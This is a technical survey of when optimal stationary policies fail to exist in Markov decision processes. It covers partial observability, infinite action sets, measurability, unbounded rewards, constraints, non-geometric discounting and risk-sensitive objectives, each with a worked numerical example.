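An agent that can't tell state A from state B faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The world moves from state to state as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent sees only an observation, which may be the same in several states. Two of the theorem's guarantees no longer hold for stationary policies based on observations. The best such policy may need to randomise, and a policy that uses memory or a clock may do better.

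Singh and colleagues show both with one example. There are two hidden states that look the same, and two actions. In each state one action is right, giving a reward of R and moving the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives −R and leaves it where it is. The right action in one state is the wrong one in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
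| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions | 8 at worst |
| See the state and act correctly | 10 |

An agent that always takes the same action is right at most once before it gets stuck. An agent that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 0 at every step. An agent that alternates makes at most one mistake, but it has to remember its last action or use a clock. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R makes the differences in reward as large as we like.

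*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it. Two cells look alike, and an agent that always takes the same direction in both loops forever and never reaches the reward. The best stationary policy chooses between east and west at random in those cells.

How much randomness an agent needs depends on how many states it cannot tell apart. Montúfar and Rauh prove that if at most k states can produce an observation, some best stationary policy chooses among at most k actions there. Changing the action probabilities at that observation lowers no state's value if the average action value stays at least as high in each of the k states. This gives k linear conditions on the probabilities, which can always be met using at most k actions. When k = 1, the observation identifies the state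 and a single action is enough, as in an ordinary MDP.

Restricting the agent to stationary policies saves memory but makes planning harder. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. For an ordinary MDP, linear programming gives an optimal policy in polynomial time.

### Acting on beliefs

The theorem holds again if the agent remembers what it has seen and uses it to form a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state. The current belief, the action and the next observation determine the next belief, so beliefs can serve as the states of a new MDP. This MDP has infinitely many states, but the contraction proof still works because rewards are bounded and the agent still has finitely many actions. Some deterministic stationary policy on beliefs is therefore optimal from every belief.

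In the two-state example, let x be the probability that the agent starts in A, and suppose it can see its rewards. All four rewards are different, so the first one reveals which state the agent was in, and its own action then tells it where it is now. From the second step onwards it can follow go/stay. Its expected return depends on the first action:

- Staying gives 17.2x + 20(1 − x) = 20 − 2.8x.
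- Going gives 18x + 19.2(1 − x) = 19.2 − 1.2x.

The optimal rule is to go if x is above 1/2, when the agent is probably in A, and to stay if x is below 1/2, when it is probably in B. The same rule covers every later step, when x is either 0 or 1. At x = 1/2 the agent earns 18.6, compared with 19 if it could see the state from the start and 15 under every stationary policy based on observations.

The improvement comes from seeing the rewards, since memory alone doesn't help at x = 1/2. An agent that can't see its rewards learns nothing, so its belief stays at 1/2. Staying and going then both have an expected reward of 1.5 at every step, so every policy earns 15.

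A policy can be optimal from every belief without being optimal from every hidden state. At x = 1/2, staying first earns 17.2 from A and 20 from B, while going first earns 18 from A and 19.2 from B, so neither choice dominates the other. The belief weights the two states, much as a starting distribution does, and someone has to supply the initial belief.

Tracking beliefs can also be difficult. Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the hidden state usually make strong assumptions, such as a known number of states, and can need a lot of data and computation. Even with finitely many hidden states, the agent may have to plan over a continuous range of beliefs.

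## When actions are infinite, or the objective is not a plain discounted sum

The theorem holds for an agent that acts on beliefs, even though there are infinitely many possible beliefs, because the agent has only finitely many actions. If it had infinitely many, there might be no best action.

### No best action

Suppose there is one state and the actions are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action a gives reward 1 − 1/a, so each action is worse than the next. With γ = 0.9, every policy has a value below 10, because the reward at each step is less than 1. Always taking action 1,000 has value 9.99, and always taking a larger action can bring the value as close to 10 as we like. So v* is 10, but no policy attains it, with or without memory.

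Most of the theory survives if we replace the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with a least upper bound. The operator T is still monotone and a contraction, so the equation still has only one solution, which in the example is 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The existence proof fails only at the step where the agent takes an action with the highest lookahead score, which may not exist. The agent can instead take an action whose score is within δ of the least upper bound. Its policy then loses at most δ/(1−γ), because a policy's loss is the discounted sum of its gaps. We call a policy ε-optimal if it is within ε of v* from every state, so δ = ε(1−γ) gives an ε-optimal policy. In the example, ε = 0.01 gives δ = 0.001, and action 1,000 just meets that margin.

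*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) proves a general theorem of this form, with assumptions on T instead of on the rewards and transitions. First, T must turn every function in some suitable class into a function in the same class. Second, for every margin, some permitted policy must come within that margin of the best score in all states at once. Both assumptions hold if the rewards are bounded and there are finitely or countably many states (countable states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). A permitted policy is optimal if it attains the best score on v* in every state.

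In the example, adding a limiting action with reward 1 guarantees a best action. More generally, the usual sufficient condition is that the action set is *compact* and the lookahead score is *upper semicontinuous*. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. Upper semicontinuous means that the score may jump up at a limit but not down.

An optimal action may not exist even when the action set is compact. Suppose a shop can set any price from 0 to 1 and its rival charges 1. The shop sells one unit if it undercuts the rival and half a unit on average if it matches. Prices just below 1 earn almost 1, but a price of 1 earns only 0.5, so there is no best price.

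A jump in the transition probabilities can also prevent an optimal policy from existing. In the two-state example, suppose the agent in A chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which reduces its immediate reward by e. Any positive effort moves the agent to B, and zero effort leaves it in A. The return from A is then 18 − e for positive e, which approaches 18 as e shrinks, but the agent never leaves A if e is 0.

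*Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2020) lists two standard sets of conditions that rule out such jumps. Both require compact action sets.

- The first asks that the reward be upper semicontinuous in the state and action together, and that the average of any bounded continuous function over the next state change continuously with both. The available actions must also vary suitably with the state.
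- The second allows jumps as the state changes. For each fixed state, the reward must be upper semicontinuous in the action, and the probability of landing in any given set must change continuously with the action.

An agent that moves along a line by a distance of its choice shows the difference between the two sets of conditions. Its probability of landing exactly on position 1 is 1 for a single distance and 0 for all others, and this jump violates the second set. The first set can still hold, because the average of a continuous function of the new position changes continuously with the distance.

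### Policies that nobody can average

If the states form a continuum, the average of v over the next state in the lookahead score is an integral. This integral makes sense only if v is *measurable*, which roughly means that for any given number, the set of states where v exceeds it has a well-defined probability. The sets assigned probabilities are usually the *Borel sets*, which we get from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions and intersections.

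Blackwell's 1965 paper on discounted problems showed that v* need not be Borel measurable, even when the reward is. In the example, which Light retells, states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the point (s, a) lies in a certain set K in the unit square, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose the process ends after one step. The agent can then earn 1 from state s exactly when some action a puts (s, a) in K, so v* is 1 on the projection of K onto the state axis and 0 elsewhere. Some Borel sets have projections that aren't Borel. If K is one of them, T maps the zero function to v*, which isn't Borel measurable.

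This also restricts policies, because a policy must be measurable for its expected return to make sense. The states from which a Borel measurable policy has any chance of earning 1 form a Borel subset of the shadow. The shadow isn't a Borel set, so this subset misses at least one state in it, and the policy earns nothing from that state although 1 is available. From any single state in the shadow, a policy that always takes the right action for that state earns 1, but no Borel measurable policy comes within 0.99 of the best value from every state. Combining policies state by state, which proved existence in finite problems, fails here because a combination of uncountably many policies may not be measurable.

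One of the two main ways round this is to tolerate failures that have probability zero. According to Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell proved that for any distribution over starting states and any ε > 0, some stationary policy is, with probability 1, at most ε worse than any rival policy. The stationary policy may depend on the distribution. Peerzada also reports that if there are countably many actions, v* is the unique bounded solution of the optimality equation.

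The other is to allow more sets. A set is *universally measurable* if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Projections of Borel sets are universally measurable. Light's theorem then gives a stationary policy that is ε-optimal from every state, provided the rewards are bounded and the transition probabilities are Borel measurable.

Bertsekas and Shreve show in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* that, for finite-horizon problems, the optimal value from a fixed starting state is the same whether we allow all universally measurable policies or only Borel measurable Markov ones. The choice of class matters only if we want one policy for all starting states. An intermediate class, the analytically measurable policies, is awkward to use because composing two analytically measurable functions may give a function that is not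 analytically measurable.

Even if every state has a best action, there may be no Borel measurable policy that picks one in every state. *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections* constructs a one-day problem of this kind. Bertsekas and Shreve's selection theorem provides a universally measurable rule that picks a best action wherever there is one. If the available actions depend on the state, there may be no Borel measurable stationary policy at all, as *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) notes. Under the compactness and continuity conditions above, neither problem arises, because some Borel measurable rule picks a best action in every state.

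### Rewards without a bound

With countably many states and finitely many actions in each, a best action always exists and measurability is not a problem. The theorem can still fail if rewards are unbounded. In *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk and Tijms (1972) construct a problem with states 1, 2, 3 and so on, restated here in terms of rewards. In state i the agent can wait, which gives no reward and leads to state i + 1, or collect a reward of (1 − 1/i)/γ^i and receive nothing afterwards.

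An agent that starts in state 1 and collects in state n has a return of (1 − 1/n)/γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.56 for n = 2, 1 for n = 10 and 1.1 for n = 100. The returns approach 1.11 but never reach it, and randomising only averages them, so no policy of any kind is optimal. Although each state has only two actions, the agent is in effect choosing among infinitely many waiting times. It can still get as close to v* as it likes in percentage terms, because waiting in the states before n and collecting in all others gets it within a fraction 1/n of v* from every state.

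Hordijk and Tijms wanted a stronger example than an earlier one by Derman. In Derman's example, no deterministic stationary rule is optimal, but a time-dependent randomised rule is. That rule takes the second action with probability 1/(2 + t) at time t, and its expected cost is minus infinity.

Peerzada describes an example of Blackwell's that has no discounting but works in much the same way. In state n, the agent can collect a prize worth 2ⁿ − 1 or wait. If it waits, it reaches state n + 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the run ends with nothing. Waiting k times before collecting gives an expected reward of (2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 2ⁿ as k grows, so v* is 2ⁿ. Every deterministic stationary policy is at least 1 short of v* from some state, because it earns exactly 1 less than v* in any state where it collects, and earns 0 if it never collects.

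Randomising does better, since an agent that collects with probability p in every state falls short by 2p/(1 + p), which is about 0.02 for p = 0.01. In finite discounted problems we can always remove the randomness by taking the action with the higher value in each state. Here that action is always to wait, so the agent would never collect. The postponement argument fails because the 1/2 chance of surviving each step exactly offsets the doubling of v*, so the postponed payment never becomes negligible.

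Ornstein studied undiscounted problems with non-negative rewards and finite optimal values. As Peerzada reports, he proved that if there are countably many states, some stationary policy comes within a given percentage of the optimal value from every state, however small that percentage is. This can fail with uncountably many states. Ornstein constructed a problem in which the agent can make its chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as it likes from any state, but every stationary policy has less than a 50% chance from some state.

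Rewards in a discounted problem may be unbounded if they don't grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The standard method uses a weight function ω(s) that is at least 1 in every state. It requires that no reward in s exceed a constant times ω(s) in absolute value, and that the expected value of ω at the next state be at most α × ω(s) for some number α. If αγ is below 1, dividing values by ω makes the problem behave like a bounded one with discount factor αγ.

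In Hordijk and Tijms's example, the natural weight is 1/γ^i, which grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step of waiting, so αγ is exactly 1 and the method narrowly fails. If the prize were (1 − 1/i) × 1.05^i instead, αγ would be 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. An agent starting in state 1 would then do best by collecting in state 5, for a return of 0.67.

Bäuerle and colleagues also allow rewards that are unbounded below, as in the savings problem with utility −1/c. Under their conditions, v* still solves the optimality equation and acting greedily with respect to v* is still optimal, but the equation may have other solutions.

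### A constraint the agent has to meet

So far the agent has maximised a single number. Suppose that in the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, it starts in A and must also spend at least 5 of its 10 discounted steps there, perhaps because someone has paid it to look after that location.

| Policy | Discounted steps in A | Value from A |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay or stay/go | 10 | 10 |
| go/stay | 1 | 18 |
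| go/go | 5.26 | 14.21 |
| Stay in A with probability 8/9, always stay in B | 5 | 14.44 |

Go/stay breaks the rule, so the best deterministic stationary policy is go/go. The randomised policy in the last row does better. It leaves A with probability 1/9 at each step, so its discounted number of steps in A is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 8/9) = 5.

No policy that meets the requirement can earn more than 14.44. As before, an agent that makes m discounted mistakes (staying in A or going in B) earns 18 − 0.8m. Either mistake leads to A, so the agent spends 1 + 0.9m discounted steps there. To meet the requirement, m must be at least 40/9, so the value is at most 14.44.

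The requirement adds one linear constraint to the linear programme for occupancies. The programme then has a solution with at most one extra positive occupancy, so the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

In this example, the agent can choose its actions according to the time instead of at random, but the policy is then no longer stationary. Suppose the agent is in A at times 0 to 5, 11 and 70 and in B at all other times. It then spends just over 5 discounted steps in A, and its value is again 14.44 to two decimal places.

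The best stationary policy also depends on where the agent starts. The randomised policy in the table never leaves B, so an agent that starts there spends no time in A and violates the requirement. From B, the best stationary policy is to always go in B and to stay in A with probability 1/9, which earns 15.56. From A, this policy meets the requirement but earns only 13.95. No stationary policy is best from both states, because it would have to spend exactly 5 discounted steps in A from either start, and any stationary policy spends more discounted steps in A when it starts there. The requirement applies to the whole run, so what the agent should do in one state depends on what it does in the others.

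### When the state supplies the randomness

A constrained problem is one case of a problem with several criteria, each with its own reward function. A policy's *performance vector* lists its value under each criterion from a fixed starting distribution. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, recall that in a finite MDP, the performance vectors of all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic stationary policies' vectors, which is the smallest convex set containing them. In the example, with time in A and reward as the criteria, the hull is the line segment from (1, 18) to (10, 10). The four deterministic stationary policies give only three points on this segment, and the best permitted point, (5, 14.44), lies between two of them.

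Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that randomising is unnecessary if the MDP is *atomless*, meaning no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In such an MDP with finitely many criteria and bounded rewards, for every policy there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same performance vector from the given starting distribution.

To see why this is plausible, suppose the agent also sees a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step, as part of the state. It can stay in A when the number is below 8/9 and go otherwise. This rule is deterministic, but it has the same effect as the biased coin. The theorem also covers much harder cases, where the random part of the state affects rewards and later moves.

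Since every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, the hard part of the proof is to show that deterministic policies already give a convex set of performance vectors. The proof joins the occupancy measures of any two deterministic policies by a continuous path of measures that also come from deterministic policies. With one criterion, the values therefore form an interval, and induction extends convexity to any finite number of criteria. The one-step case of the result includes Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a classical result about the values that several atomless measures can take jointly.

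### Plans that the agent will abandon

With discounting by powers of γ, whether the agent prefers a reward of 10 at one time or 15 a step later depends only on whether 15γ exceeds 10, however far off the two rewards are. Other weights don't have this property.

Suppose a reward t steps ahead has weight 1/(1 + t). Then 10 now is worth 10, and 15 one step later is worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. If both rewards are five steps further off, the 10 is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and the 15 is worth 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Five steps later, it faces the first choice again and takes the 10.

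When the discount weights are not geometric, the result depends on whether time is measured from a fixed date or from each new decision. If it is measured from a fixed date and the weights have a finite sum, a finite MDP still has an optimal policy. The proof works as before once we add time to the state, and the optimal policy is stationary in this enlarged problem. The weights 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, so they give a finite value to a single reward but not to an endless stream of positive rewards. If the agent instead measures time from the present at each decision, the plan that is best now may require later actions that the agent won't then want to take.

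In the two-state example, with the earlier discount factors of 0.4 for the first step and 0.9 for every later one, the best plan is to follow stay/go once and go/stay from then on. But an agent that restarts the weights at every step makes the same plan each time, so it always follows stay/go and never switches.

| What the agent does | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows stay/go once, then go/stay | 8.2 | 10.2 |
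| Follows go/stay from the start | 8 | 10 |
| Makes a new plan at every step | 5 | 7 |

These values use the agent's own weights at the start, so by its own standards it would do better to commit to go/stay immediately than to remain free to choose.

### Discounting gains and losses differently

Bäuerle and colleagues replace multiplication by γ with a more general discount function δ. For example, δ could multiply gains by 0.9 and losses by 0.5, since people may discount the two at different rates. The value of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ is r₀ + δ(r₁ + δ(r₂ + δ(r₃))).

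If we compute this value for each run and take the expectation last, the best action can depend on past rewards. Suppose the agent receives r₁ and then reaches a state where the reward r₂ is 0. For r₃ it can choose between a certain 3.8 and a fair coin toss that pays 10 or −10. The certain reward adds 0.729 × 3.8 = 2.77 to the value. A win adds 7.29, but the effect of a loss depends on r₁. If r₁ was 0, a loss makes the value from r₁ onward negative and subtracts 1.25, so the toss adds 3.02 on average. If r₁ was 20, that value stays positive and a loss subtracts 2.25, so the toss adds only 2.52 on average. The agent should therefore toss the coin if r₁ was 0 and take the certain reward if r₁ was 20, although it is in the same state in both cases.

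The alternative is to take an expectation at every step before discounting further back:

v(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) δ(v(s′))].

The certain reward then scores 3.42 and the toss scores (9 − 5)/2 = 2, so the agent takes the certain reward whatever came before. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this equation has a solution and some stationary policy is optimal. An earlier paper that took the expectation last had found an infinite system of Bellman equations and optimal policies that depend on history. When δ is multiplication by γ, the two methods agree because multiplying by a constant before or after averaging gives the same result.

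### When only the distant future counts

Some objectives are at the opposite extreme from discounting and give no weight to any single time step. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) use a *diffuse charge*, which assigns every set of time steps a weight between 0 and 1, with weight 1 for the whole infinite sequence and weight 0 for each single step. The weight of two disjoint sets combined is the sum of their weights, but this need not hold for infinitely many sets. A policy's score is the average of its expected rewards under these weights. Long-run average reward is a special case, in which the set of even steps has weight 1/2.

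In 2023, Neyman proved that in a finite MDP, every Blackwell-optimal policy, such as go/stay in the two-state example, is optimal for all diffuse charges that satisfy his *time value of money principle*. Under this principle, one stream of rewards is worth at least as much as another if its running total is at least as high at every step. In particular, receiving a reward earlier never makes it worth less.

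Flesch and colleagues use an "even-or-odd" MDP with three states and no randomness to show what can happen without the principle. At each odd-numbered step, the agent chooses to receive either 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next step.

The charge has two parts, each with weight 1/2. The first is spread evenly over the odd steps. For every power of 2, the second lies entirely on the multiples of that power. An ordinary probability distribution can't do this, because no step is a multiple of every power of 2, but a diffuse charge can, because it doesn't have to add up over infinitely many sets.

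To do well on the first part, the agent should take the reward immediately at almost every odd step, while the second part only requires it to delay the reward at a small share of them. If it delays only just before each multiple of 2ⁿ, it gets the full 1/2 from the second part and loses only 1/2ⁿ from the first, so its score is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10 this is about 0.999.

A score of 1 is impossible. To lose nothing on the first part, the agent would have to delay with a long-run frequency of zero. The rewards at even steps would then also have a frequency of zero, even among the multiples of any given power of 2, so the second part would contribute nothing and the score would be 1/2. The same conflict prevents randomised policies from scoring 1, so no policy is optimal.

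This charge violates Neyman's principle because it makes some rewards worth more when they arrive later. Rewards of 1 at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on are worth 1/4 in total, but the same rewards one step later, at the multiples of 4, are worth 1/2. Flesch and colleagues also point out that some charges that violate the principle lead to a milder failure, where an optimal policy exists but no stationary policy is optimal.

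### Caring about risk

An agent may care about the spread of its returns as well as their average. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* studies the objective

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θG)],

where G is the return and θ is a nonzero number that describes the agent's attitude to risk. For small θ this is roughly the average return plus θ/2 times its variance, so a negative θ means that the agent dislikes risk.

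Suppose that at every step the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 2.2. The toss pays 1.1 on average, so with the ordinary objective the agent always takes it. With θ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, the toss at the first step is worth only as much as a guaranteed 0.81, so the agent takes the guaranteed 1.

The agent is less averse to later tosses because discounting shrinks both the rewards and the differences between them. At time t, discounting multiplies both by 0.9^t, which has the same effect as replacing θ with θ × 0.9^t. The toss is worth the same as a certain reward of 0.995 at time 10 and 1.006 at time 11. So the best policy takes the certain reward at times 0 to 10 and the toss from time 11 on. The policy has to depend on time even though the agent's situation never changes.

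The agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards, because they multiply the exponential for every option by the same factor. This is special to the exponential. Suppose the agent instead wants to maximise its chance of a return of at least 10.5. Taking the certain reward for ever gives 10, so it has to gamble at some point. If it tosses first and wins 2.2, it needs (10.5 − 2.2)/0.9 = 9.22 from the next step onwards, and the certain reward then guarantees success. If it loses, it needs 10.5/0.9 = 11.67 and has to gamble again. Its best action at time 1 therefore depends on what it has already earned.

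With the exponential objective, as noted earlier, some optimal policy eventually stops depending on time. The 2026 paper gives a new proof for finite problems, citing several steps of an earlier proof as hard to verify. The main step is to show that one stationary policy is optimal for every θ close enough to 0 on a given side. The argument resembles the one for Blackwell optimality, but here each policy's value is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The difference between two such values therefore can't change sign infinitely often near 0. The factor θ × γ^t shrinks towards 0 as time passes, and once it is close enough, the agent can follow the same stationary policy for ever. In the coin example, this happens when the factor is between −0.166 and 0.

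The argument requires a finite problem, because with countably many states the waiting time may have no upper limit. Suppose that in state n, which the agent never leaves, the coin pays 0 or 2 + 2/n. State 10 is the example above, where the agent switches to the toss at time 11. In state 100 the toss pays only 1.01 on average, and the agent switches at time 31. As n grows, the advantage of the toss shrinks towards 0 and the switch comes later. At every time, the best action has yet to change in some states, so no policy that is optimal from every state ever becomes stationary, even though all the rewards are between 0 and 4.

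Adding the missing information to the state makes the optimal policy stationary again. For the exponential objective, this information is the current factor θ × γ^t, which the Bellman equation in the 2026 paper includes as a second argument of the value function. For the target of 10.5, it is the return x that the agent still needs. After receiving a reward r, the agent needs (x − r)/γ, so the current state and x are enough to choose an action. Both additions turn a finite problem into one with infinitely many states.
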